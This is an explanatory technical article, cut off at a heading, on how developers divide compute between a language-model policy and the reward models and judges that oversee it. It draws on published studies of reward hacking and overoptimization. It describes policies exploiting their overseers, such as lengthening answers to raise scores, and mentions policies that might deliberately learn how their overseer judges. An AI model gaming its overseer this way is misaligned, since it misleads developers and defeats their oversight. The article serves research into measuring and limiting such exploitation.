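# Dividing a fixed compute budget between a policy and the systems that oversee it

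## What the budget pays for and how exploitation is measured

Developers train a large language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages shape the model's answers, and much of that work now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and any model that scores, labels, criticises or checks its outputs is called an overseer.

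A developer with a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, must divide it between the policy and its overseers. More compute for the policy allows a larger model or a longer training run, while more for the overseers allows better judgements of what the policy writes. Giving the overseers too little is risky because training reinforces whatever they reward, including their mistakes, so a policy under enough training pressure drifts toward outputs that score well but aren't good. The developer's choice can be expressed as the overseer share, which is overseer compute divided by the total compute for policy and overseers.

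### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that gave the loop its familiar form. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings from 33,000 prompts.

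A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. For each pair of answers, the training loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss pushes r₁ above r₂. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer.

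Once the reward model was trained, the policy answered prompts from a new set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labelled anything during this step. The method is attractive because a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score as many answers as training requires.

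Later systems use the same loop with different components. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for instance, draws 128 prompts at each step and has the policy write 16 answers to each one. A large language model compares the answers in pairs, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then updates the policy to favour answers that did better than the others in their group.

Overseers come in several kinds. A reward model reads an answer and returns a score. A judge is a language model that gives a verdict on request, and a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. A weaker supervisor is a less capable model whose labels train a more capable one. A critic points out flaws in an answer to help a judge or a person evaluate it. In debate, copies of the policy argue against each other before a weaker judge. A verifier checks finished answers at inference, when the model is in use, so that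 the system can return the best of several. Where a task allows it, developers replace the overseer model with a simple program, such as one that compares a maths answer with the answer key. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) split a training budget into rollouts, updates and feedback, and put the compute used by such programs at close to zero.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

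The proxy score is the score that training raises, and the gold score is a reference that stands for true quality. The two usually rise together early in training. Exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, occurs when the proxy score rises and the gold score doesn't.

*QUBRIC* (2026), a study of training against written grading criteria, contains a mild case of exploitation. One of the three judges it tested gave higher rewards to longer responses. The policy trained on that judge's scores hit its length limit more often. Compared with the policy trained on the default judge's scores, it tied on one comparison and did slightly worse on the rest.

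Random noise in the proxy score explains some of the shortfall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, where the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then partly means choosing outputs whose noise happens to be high. If both components follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, the gold score is expected to rise half as much as the proxy score. But in this model the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, and in the paper's experiments it did fall after a certain point. So a learned reward model's errors are worse than independent, normally distributed noise, because some kinds of output are bad but score highly, and optimization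 finds them.

Researchers mostly use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved the policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over many outputs from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. InstructGPT's developers also subtracted a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, to discourage the policy from producing outputs that the reward model might score wrongly.

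Best-of-n sampling optimizes against an overseer without training anything. The policy writes n outputs, and the overseer picks the one it scores highest. If no two outputs tie, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. To see why, let u be an output's score percentile among all possible outputs, from 0 to 1. Ordinary sampling makes every u equally likely, while the best of n samples has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the formula. Four samples give 0.64 nats and sixteen give 1.8. The divergence grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues reached about 6 nats with 1,000 samples and needed 60,000 to reach 10.

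KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same optimization method, but not for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also build up a large KL divergence through changes unrelated to reward. A statement like "exploitation began at 10 nats" therefore means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

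The gold score is the expensive part. If true quality means human preference, then every point on every curve needs enough human comparisons to measure a small difference. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold model" labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with both models. Because the gold model is a program, they could query it at any point and trace how the gold score first rises and then falls as KL divergence grows.

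In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to language-model judges. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes. They then froze it as the gold model and used it to label the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

A gold model is also a learned model, so its scores can be wrong. Raychev and colleagues report that their gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but note that agreement on human-written stories doesn't establish that its preferences stay reliable on what a policy writes after heavy training. In both studies the gold model and the proxies share an architecture or a model family, so they may make the same errors, which would not show up as a gap between their scores. The gold model's labels are also cleaner than human ones. InstructGPT's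 contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, while the labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model are always consistent. These problems probably make exploitation look milder than it would against human judgement. Comparisons between overseers within the same experiment seem more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### Counting operations

Compute is usually counted in arithmetic operations, with a method that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model multiplies each of its parameters by some input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with P parameters uses about 2PT operations to process T tokens, whether it reads or writes them. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This pass takes about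 4PT operations, twice as many as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, explains that this is because the system must compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training on T tokens therefore takes about 6PT operations in total.

Suppose a policy with 8 billion parameters writes a 1,000-token answer. Writing it takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Updating the policy on that answer takes three times as many, 4.8 × 10¹³. The policy's total is therefore 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, or 8PT, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the compute for its training runs.

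Now add a reward model of the same size. It only has to read the answer, for 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, which brings the total to 8.0 × 10¹³ and the overseer share to 20%. Replace it with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that reads the answer and writes 3,000 tokens of its own. The judge handles 4,000 tokens, spends 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, and takes a share of 50%. The parameter count hasn't changed and neither has the answer. All the extra cost comes from the judge's writing. (Both sums ignore the prompt, which every model involved also has to read.)

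Real training runs depart from this sum in ways that can move the share a lot.

A KL penalty also requires running a frozen copy of the starting policy on every answer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10PT with the frozen copy and 8PT without it. Including the copy lowers the example's overseer shares from 20% to 17% and from 50% to 44%.

Dropped answers have a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the overseer's share of the compute. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so a group whose answers all earned the same reward contributes nothing, and the software can discard it before the update. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of training agents with an 8-billion-parameter policy, generation took 89% of the policy's operations and updates took 11%, partly because of these discarded groups and partly because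 the generation count includes everything the agent reads. If the example's policy had that split, the reward model's share would rise from 20% to 47% and the reasoning judge's from 50% to 78%. The lower figures assume that the policy trains on everything it writes.

In the 2PT rule, P should count only the parameters active for each token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token. Using the total for P would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold.

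The 2PT rule omits the part of attention that compares each token with the preceding text, which takes more compute per token as that text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because their contexts ran to about 1,000 tokens. By their formula, it equals the 2P term when the context reaches twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 4,096, common in models of about 8 billion parameters, that happens near 49,000 tokens. 2PT therefore underestimates the compute used by a judge that reads a long agent transcript and then reasons about it.

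The number of operations also doesn't determine how long a model takes to run. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a model reads a text in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time, running the whole network again for each. While the model writes, the chip may spend longer fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, although serving many answers at once spreads the fetching time across them. *PEARL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports one stretch in which reading made up 97% of the tokens and 26% of the time. By those figures, writing a token took about eighty times as long as reading one.

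*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the time for a reward model that only reads as a negligible part of a training step. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), the policy's generation takes nearly 70% of the step on average. So a reward model with a 20% share of operations may add almost no time to a run, but a reasoning judge that generates three tokens for every one of the policy's could easily become the slowest part.

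Some published cost tables leave out the overseer, so they don't show how compute was divided between it and the policy. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) carefully accounts for its policy's operations but excludes judge calls, because billing figures for the judge were unavailable. The paper notes that these calls outnumbered the policy's answers, since some answers needed two verdicts and failed calls had to be rerun.

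### Size, compute and capability

Knowing that an overseer is half the size of the policy isn't enough to determine how much compute it uses or how good it is.

A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters might oversee the same 8-billion-parameter policy. For each 1,000-token answer, the judge reads and writes 4,000 tokens in total, which takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. The policy uses 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to write the answer. The judge therefore uses twice as much compute as generation, despite having half as many parameters as the policy. It accounts for a third of the total once the policy's update is included.

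The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between policy and overseer on the task at hand. The overseer's task is judging, and parameter count only loosely predicts how well it does this. *QUBRIC* trained the same policy from the same starting point, once with a 235-billion-parameter judge and once with a 32-billion-parameter one. The results on three benchmarks were 71.2, 39.5 and 41.3 with the large judge, and 71.9, 38.5 and 42.8 with the small one. The paper's explanation is that the judge's job was to apply a given list of criteria reliably, and general ability beyond that added little.

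*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, changing only the judge between runs. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge, built as a probe (a small scoring layer on top of the model's internal activations), raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text, the policy reached 0.594. The result shows that a judge less than half the policy's size can be the better use of compute. It doesn't prove that small judges are better, because the two judges also differ in design and another language model, GPT-4o, did the final grading.

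Even a direct measurement of judging ability can mislead. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs often trained worse policies. An overseer's ability depends on which outputs it has to judge, and those outputs keep changing during training.

### One-off costs and recurring ones

Some spending on the overseer happens only once, such as collecting labels, which takes money and people's time more than compute. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at a time to get more comparisons from their work, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023).

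Training the overseer also takes a one-off, usually modest, amount of compute. Training on a text takes three times as much compute as reading it, so training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers takes as much as scoring 600,000 answers. At the 2,048 answers per step of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, scoring would use that much compute in fewer than 300 steps. Reasoning judges take more compute to train when developers use reinforcement learning, because the judge has to write out many trial verdicts and learn from them in its own training loop.

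The budget seldom includes the overseer's pretraining, because developers start from an existing model, either an earlier version of the policy or one that another company has released. This saves a lot of compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), while training the largest InstructGPT policy with PPO took 60.

Training the overseer once may not be enough. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like those the overseer learned from. The remedy is to collect comparisons of the newer outputs and train the overseer again. The InstructGPT paper describes this process as repeatable, although most of its comparisons came from the policy before reinforcement learning.

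The overseer uses compute to score every output, in both training and deployment. In training, its verdicts change the policy's parameters. Scoring stops when training stops, and every later user benefits without further scoring. In deployment, the overseer checks or selects answers before they reach users, the policy's parameters stay fixed, and scoring continues for as long as the product runs. Without the parameter update, the policy's compute falls from 8PT to 2PT, so the same overseer takes up a much larger share of the total. The table gives both shares for a 1,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter policy, where each reasoning judge writes 3,000 tokens.

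| Overseer | Operations per answer | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B reward model | 0.2 × 10¹³ | 3% | 11% |
| 8B reward model | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20% | 50% |
| 4B reasoning judge | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 33% | 67% |
| 8B reasoning judge | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 50% | 80% |
| 32B reasoning judge | 25.6 × 10¹³ | 80% | 94% |

Published work has allowed more than three written tokens per answer token. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's checks of maths solutions tended to be longer than the solutions, because it went through them step by step. They let their own trained verifiers write up to twice the length of a solution, and sampled up to 32 separate checks of each one.

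Best-of-n also puts less pressure on the overseer than a long training run can. It shifts the outputs by only a couple of nats for any practical n, while a long training run can shift them much further and gives the policy thousands of steps in which to learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. A developer who reuses the training overseer as the deployment check probably gets less from it than the compute it uses would suggest, because training has already pushed the policy toward whatever that overseer scores too highly.

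### Published sizes

InstructGPT's developers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion. They say the smaller model saved a lot of compute, and that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for another component of PPO. The reward model was about 3% of the size of the largest policy. The overseer's share of compute was less than 1%, because the reward model reads each token once, while the policy both generates the token and trains on it.

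A year later, Meta instead started the *Llama 2* reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and kept its architecture, apart from the output layer, so that the reward models and the policy would draw on the same pretraining. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If both are the same size as the policy and read every answer, they use 4PT of compute and the policy uses 8PT, so the overseers' share is one third.

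In recent work, the judge is sometimes much smaller than the policy and sometimes much larger. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, uses a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters to supply rewards for a policy with hundreds of billions. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, published the same month, uses a judge with 235 billion parameters (22 billion active) for a policy with 31.6 billion (3.2 billion active), which makes the judge about seven times the policy's size by either count.

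With a judge that large, the number of calls becomes the main design concern. Comparing every pair among 16 answers to a prompt would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA's team arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. Even so, the judge uses 8.8 × 10¹³ operations to read two 1,000-token answers, while the policy uses 2.6 × 10¹³ to write one such answer and train on it. The overseer's share of compute is therefore 77%, not counting the reasoning the judge writes. The policy's private reasoning, which the judge never reads, would lower that share by adding to the policy's compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later NVIDIA model that relies on a judge of the same size, went back to comparing every pair to get a cleaner training signal. With 16 answers per prompt, that multiplies the judge's compute by 7.5.

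## How reward model size and data limit exploitation

Overseers in published work range from about 3% of the policy's size to seven times its size. To choose within that range, a developer needs to know how much exploitation a larger or better-trained overseer prevents. Gao and colleagues measured this for learned reward models in 2022, and most later measurements are based on their design.

In their main experiment, they varied only the size of the reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the comparisons the same. They left out two reward models below 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance. They ran the experiment with both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

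One prompt in the study was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Selecting the best of 10 samples with a 12-million-parameter reward model gave "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Selecting the best of 100 gave a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score on this prompt recovered with many more samples. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

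### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that the later scores fit two formulas:

- For best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

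The coefficients α and β differ by method and reward model. In both formulas, αd is the benefit of optimizing and the other term is the loss from exploitation. The best-of-n loss grows as d², so it soon overtakes the benefit. The reinforcement learning loss grows only a little faster than d, and the curve turns down later and more gently.

The researchers found these formulas by trial, not from a theory, and the second one can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the first using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the gold scores still followed its prediction when they ran best-of-n with up to 60,000.

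Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/2β, as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd.

A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. The table shows by how much, for invented coefficients with α fixed at 0.75.

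| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.3 nats | 0.56 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 3.5 nats | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 55 nats | 1.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 245 nats | 3.13 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the best-of-n peak by 25% and the reinforcement learning peak by 69%. (The coefficients of the two formulas aren't on a common scale, so the table doesn't show which method is better.)

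To get that gain, the developer also has to optimize for longer. Best-of-n needs about 91 samples per prompt to reach the later peak, up from 25. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to the length of the run. The peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 15.6, so the run must be about twice as long. A developer who stops early gains much less from the better reward model. In best-of-n, the exploitation loss is β times the KL divergence, so at 1 nat the same cut in β adds only 0.05 to the gold score.

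### What a larger reward model changes

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so the researchers held it constant and used β alone to fit the differences between sizes. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. On a logarithmic trend, each tenfold increase in size lowers β by about the same amount but multiplies the compute for scoring an answer by ten.

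Even those demanding steps look worthwhile under the formula for the reinforcement learning peak, because the peak's height depends exponentially on α/β. But the formula's predictions soon go beyond the evidence. Lowering β once more in the example, to 0.15, would put the peak near 3,000 nats. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the 2022 results with open models, and most of its PPO runs stayed below 150 nats.

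Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Since the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the effect of random noise, which can slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. They attribute β mostly to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons a reward model learned from, it will keep rewarding extra length in answers far longer than those, even when the extra length no longer helps. On this interpretation, a larger reward model has a smaller β because its scores are more accurate on unfamiliar outputs. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't separate the two kinds of error.

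In these runs, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. The researchers suspect that this result depends on training settings.

Gao and colleagues also left out deliberate manipulation, in which a policy works out how its overseer judges and acts on that knowledge. The policies of 2022 couldn't do this, and the researchers warn that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can. That is a good reason not to extrapolate the curves to current models.

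### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited a reward model about as much as a smaller one did. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and again against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from the optimization. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If larger policies had exploited the reward models more, the overseer would have to grow along with the policy.

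The researchers had expected the larger policy to find the reward model's faults sooner. They suggest that this kind of training resembles Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this view, a larger policy starts with a better prior but gets equally faulty evidence.

If the result holds generally, the overseer's share of compute can fall as policies grow. A 3-billion-parameter reward model takes 38% of the compute with the smaller policy and 11% with the larger one, by the operation counts used earlier. However, two policy sizes a factor of five apart are weak evidence for a general rule, and the paper lists this among its limitations.

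Researchers still dispute how much the capability gap between policy and judge matters, and later results conflict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against one weak judge, and the proportion of newly credited criteria that stronger judges rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. With a reasoning judge, however, Raychev and colleagues saw the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peak around step 320 and that of an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. They counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the larger policy may simply have moved away from its starting point faster.

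The finding that larger policies gain less has held up better. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies against a 32-billion-parameter reward model and found that the improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They had no gold model, so they couldn't tell whether the large policy exploited the reward model more or just had less left to learn from it.

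### Buying comparisons instead of parameters

A developer can also improve a reward model by training it on more comparisons. This takes extra compute only once and, unlike using a larger model, doesn't increase the compute needed to score each answer.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less exploitation, though α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

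Extra training compute didn't make up for a shortage of labels. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data increased, but they didn't cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. That last finding contradicted other internal results at OpenAI and may be an artefact of the set-up, according to the paper.

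The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it's true, a developer planning a long training run should usually prefer a small reward model trained on many labels to a large one trained on few, because the small one takes less compute to score each answer.

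The range of questions the labels cover matters, as well as the number of labels. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 maths questions. For a training set of a given size, the reward models did better with more questions and fewer solutions per question.

At the other end of the scale, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. They then measured the loss on three kinds of test:

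- On well-written answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, loss fell as a power law in the amount of data for every model size.
- On questions with a known correct answer, mainly the larger models improved.
- On subjective preferences there was no trend with either size or data.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results partly to the tests, some of which favour longer or richer answers, while their reward models became more neutral about style as they scaled up. The first kind of test comes closest to exploitation, since a policy that exploits its overseer also produces answers that look good but aren't. So the results are encouraging for a developer who can get millions of votes for free, although training on those votes still takes compute. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, one pass over 15 million pairs takes as much compute as scoring 90 million answers of that length.

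### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

The reinforcement learning formula predicts how much a developer gains by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k, and if α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

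Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With α = 0.75, β = 0.25 and d = 7.4, four rounds add 2.6 to a score of 1.85. Retraining doesn't change the noise captured in α. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k because it doesn't hold at very short distances. They left the experiment to others.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF on a small scale, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. With a single round, gold scores collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds they stayed positive. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained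 in every configuration.

The best configuration trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original state every round. Carrying the policy over between rounds, which is closer to what the formula assumes, did worst. Once a policy had exploited one reward model heavily, the next reward model couldn't correct it, and average gold scores never rose above zero in the last two rounds. This is not quite a fair test of the prediction, because every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, whether or not the gold score had already peaked.

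Because the policy restarts each round, four rounds use four times the policy compute of one, and only the last policy is kept. Reward model training grows too, because each round repeats all the earlier data. By the fourth round, it has processed ten rounds' worth of comparisons. With reward models this small, the repeated policy runs use most of the compute, so retraining lowers the overseer's share unless labels are counted as part of it. The 160-million-parameter reward models did consistently better than the 70-million-parameter ones, so retraining didn't remove the benefit of size.

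### How many comparisons a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean scaling law for data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain in gold score grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

The law comes from a model with a large pool of possible answers, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the pool is relevant to each prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so only about 2pM relevant answers have any label. At best, a policy can pick the highest-scoring of those. The expected maximum of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N), so the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)), however good the reward model is. Separately, a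 policy whose divergence from its starting point is at most K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The lower of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of it.

Past the point where K equals log(pM), further optimization has nothing more to extract from the labels and risks exploiting the reward model. Their advice is to set K at about log(pM). Turned around, that means M must grow like e^K. Doubling K squares e^K, so the developer needs roughly the square of the original number of comparisons. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 6 nats call for about 400 comparisons, 12 nats for about 163,000 and 24 nats for 26 billion. Each doubling of K raises the gold score by a factor of only √2, or 41%. (The real value of p and the constants are unknown, so these numbers show the rate of growth and aren't recommended dataset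 sizes.)

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then measured how the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with up to 8,192 samples, grew with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. The evidence for the square root is clearer in the two larger reward models with noise-free labels. The data firmly establish that returns to comparisons are roughly logarithmic, but the exact form is less certain.

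The model behind the law also makes the unrealistic assumption that comparisons carry no information about answers outside the comparisons. A real reward model has to generalize to new answers, and in these experiments the test prompts were different from the training prompts. The law can still be a good description, with p standing in for how well the labels generalize, but the fit doesn't confirm the mechanism.

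Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies either. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, both of which need far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues collected about 4,000 comparisons over their four rounds, and the logarithm of 4,000 is 8.3. Their best configuration had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats, so a developer who stopped PPO at log M would stop much too early.

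### What larger reward models bought in larger training runs

Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using a reward model of either 9 or 32 billion parameters. Both reward models learned from the same data. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and general knowledge. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7. The compute figures are our own, calculated from the operation counts used earlier for answers of equal length.

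| Reward model | Answers per prompt | Average score | Relative compute | Overseer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 6.0 | 47% |

The larger reward model's gain of 1.2 points is modest, as the paper says, but using the compute for more answers per prompt did worse. The large reward model with 4 answers per prompt beat the small one with 16, on less than 40% of the compute. Counting PPO's other networks would favour the large reward model even more, since they use the same compute per answer in every row. Differences of half a point could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the large reward model matched the small one with a quarter of the answers and much less compute.

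But on AlignBench, which tests general answer quality in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences. They also found that using a reward model to pick the best of several answers improved scores far more than training the policy on its rewards, so the policy misses much of what a better reward model can detect.

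*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, covers a wider range of sizes, using reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its rewards by writing longer answers, and much of its improvement on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, disappeared after a correction for style. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also gave the highest corrected score. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model, and coding results differed by less than 1%.

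That improvement required shifting much of the budget to the reward model. If the reward model reads everything the policy writes, its share of compute rises from 20% at 7 billion parameters to 72% at 72 billion, and total compute nearly triples. NVIDIA's team also got part of the benefit without enlarging the reward model. By changing how the training loss averages over tokens and limiting extreme rewards, they kept training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model stable for 950 steps instead of 350. In a separate run with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures.

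Coste and colleagues trained five reward models instead of one large one, using the same comparisons but different random seeds. They rewarded each answer with the lowest of the five scores, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. An answer that exploits a fault in one model then gains little unless the others share the fault. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Both scoring rules eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even at 12,500 samples. With PPO, the rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

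The ensembles still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy's 1.4 billion. But all five reward models have to score every answer, which at that size raises the overseer share of compute from 19% with one reward model to 54%.

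## Making a language-model judge larger or letting it reason longer

A developer can improve a reward model only through its size and training, but can also let a language-model judge reason for longer. A judge with P parameters that reads a 1,000-token answer and writes only a verdict uses about 2,000P operations. Doubling the judge's size doubles that figure, and so does letting it write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but the reasoning takes more time.

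Two studies from 2026 trained policies against judges that reasoned before answering and judges that answered directly. Larger judges helped in both studies, but the results on reasoning were nearly opposite. In one study, judges that answered directly usually produced the better policies. In the other, policies exploited directly answering judges of every size, while policies trained against small reasoning judges earned very high gold scores.

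### What larger judges added

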